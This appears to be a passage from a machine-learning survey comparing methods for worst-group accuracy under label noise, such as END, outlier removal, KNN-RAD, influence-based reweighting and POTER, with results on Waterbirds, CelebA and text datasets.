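For a linear model with many independent features, Oh and colleagues prove that uncertain examples tend to be those for which the usual cues fail, and that they are mislabeled no more often than the data as a whole. High-loss examples are mislabeled much more often. If a fraction $\eta$ of all labels is wrong, the mislabeled share among the fraction $\theta$ of the data with the highest loss is at least $\min(1,\eta/\theta)$, apart from an error that vanishes as the number of features grows. With 10% noise, the tenth of the data with the highest loss would be almost entirely mislabeled.

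END's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.8% without label noise and 81.8% with 30% label noise. On CelebA, it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%. Minority groups made up as much as 30% of the selected Waterbirds images, compared with 5% of the training set. On the drug data, worst-group error was 0.785 for END and 0.860 for standard training, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

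The method's accuracy depends heavily on its details. END misses the gull in the forest if the network is confident that it is a landbird, and the penalty on overconfidence is meant to prevent this. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% label noise was 57.0%. It was 45.9% with the penalty and an ordinary loss, and 71.6% with an ordinary loss and no penalty. Oh and colleagues stress that all these versions beat *Just Train Twice*, but that method reached only 2.7%, and two of the versions did worse than standard training.

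Entropy can also fail to distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones that are hard for other reasons. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked networks as they learned to classify medical images. Mislabeled images kept a high entropy throughout training, but so did some correctly labeled ones. A harmless mole labeled as melanoma had almost the same entropy curve as a hard but correctly labeled mole. This seems to contradict END, which relies on mislabeled examples having ordinary entropy. A likely explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that a mislabeled example's entropy rises when a network starts to fit its wrong label, which END's bounded loss is meant to prevent.

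Li and colleagues separate hard, correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones by giving the entropy a sign, positive when the model's prediction agrees with the recorded label and negative when it disagrees. They sum the signed values over all passes through the data. A hard, correctly labeled image usually starts negative and turns positive as the network learns, while a mislabeled image tends to stay negative. They assign some images to an invented class and use the average score of those images as the cutoff. They did not test the method on spurious correlations, where it could fail because a network that keeps relying on the background will also disagree with the label of the gull in the forest for most of training.

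### Removing outliers and correcting labels

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, remove outliers from the error set before upweighting it. They measure how far each example lies from the center of its class in the network's last hidden layer, adjusting for the class's spread in each direction. Misclassified examples that lie too far from the center get their normal weight.

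Chen and colleagues tested outlier removal on the natural label errors in two text datasets, without flipping any labels themselves. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with standard training, 75.5% with *Just Train Twice* and 77.3% after removing outliers. On FEVER, where a model checks claims against evidence, removal left worst-group accuracy at about 50% but raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%. They also read 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. On FEVER, 24 of the outliers and one of the other examples had wrong labels, and on MultiNLI, ten and four did. One FEVER claim that a song dated from 1968 was labeled "supported", though the year in the evidence was 1998.

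Most of the outliers were therefore correctly labeled, and hardly any came from the MultiNLI group that improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing outliers shifts the boundaries between classes. They also used upweight factors of at most 4, so by the arithmetic above, wrong labels would carry at least as much weight as correct ones in the majority groups only at noise rates of 20% or more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether outlier removal could prevent a collapse.

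Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels, replacing each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbors in the network's feature space. A trained network groups pictures of the same class together, so at 20% noise about 80% of a picture's neighbors should have the right label. The method needs more neighbors when there is more noise. One round of voting fixed most of the flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, and they then ran RAD on the corrected data. At 30% noise, this combination, KNN-RAD, kept worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 86.9%, compared with 19.5% for RAD alone.

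That result relies on features from a network trained without wrong labels. When Jo and colleagues let the noise affect the whole pipeline, KNN-RAD fell to 68.9%. They also flipped labels only in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, KNN-RAD reached 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped but only 7.5% with 60% flipped, though 60% is just 144 pictures, or 3% of the training set. When most of a picture's neighbors have the same wrong label, the vote keeps that label. The drop on CelebA was smaller, from 79.4% to 63.7%.

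### Weights from a clean reference set

Two newer methods compare the training data with a small set of examples whose labels and groups people have checked. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, ask how each training example affects the loss on that set. They train a network on most of the training data and retrain its last layer on the rest, with a weight for each example. If example $i$ gains a little weight, the loss $L_g$ of group $g$ in the checked set changes at the rate

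$$-\nabla L_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's own loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The method raises the weights of examples that lower the loss, with most attention to the groups that are doing worst, then retrains the last layer and repeats. A mislabeled example usually makes the checked set's loss higher, so its weight shrinks toward zero.

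On clean data, this method reached worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 78.5% on MultiNLI. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels used to train the last layer, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all mislabeled minority examples received weights near zero. However, the labels used to train the rest of the network stayed clean, an advantage KNN-RAD also had in its original test.

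POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, sets its weights before any training on the task. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here it moves the training examples of each class onto checked examples with the same label, and the cost is the squared distance between features from a network trained on general images. Each training example gets a number $f_i$ that states how much the total cost would change if the example had slightly more weight. Its weight in training is then proportional to

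$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the checked waterbirds, so it is expensive to move and gets little weight. A typical waterbird on water also gets little weight, because the training data contain far more such pictures than the reference set has room for. This competition for room matters: when Jo and colleagues replaced it with the plain distance to the nearest checked examples, worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds dropped from 90.9% to 76.7%.

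The next table compares worst-group accuracies for the methods with published figures on both image datasets. The END and standard-training figures come from Oh and colleagues, the first KNN-RAD row from Stromberg and colleagues, and the last two rows from Jo and colleagues:

| Method | Labels with noise | Waterbirds, no flips | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no flips | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
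| Standard training | All training labels | 68.7% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 48.5% |
| END | All training labels | 82.8% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| KNN-RAD | Last layer's data only | 90.9% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 79.5% |
| KNN-RAD | All training labels | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | All training labels | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

POTER is clearly better than END on clean data, but the two perform about equally on CelebA at 30% noise. With 60% of the minority groups' labels flipped, POTER reached 78.3% on Waterbirds, over 70 points more than KNN-RAD. On CivilComments at 30% noise, POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR all scored within half a point of 63%.

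All of these comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, who had less reason to tune the older methods well. Independent checks are also scarce. Jo and colleagues copied their noise results for *Just Train Twice* and END from the 2022 paper because END's code is not public.

All the remedies use group labels on validation data, at least for tuning. The influence-based method and POTER also need them to set the weights, though POTER tolerates some imperfection. On Waterbirds, POTER reached 89.8% with about 60 checked pictures. It reached 82.5% when Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels, so that about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were actually landbirds. Without any group labels it reached 89.3%, but that depended on a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

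If a clean, group-labeled validation set is available, deep feature reweighting can retrain the last layer on a group-balanced part of it, so noise in the training labels could harm only the features. Qiao and colleagues list the method at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA with clean training data. Jo and colleagues leave this simple baseline out of their noise tables, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate weighting methods improve on it.
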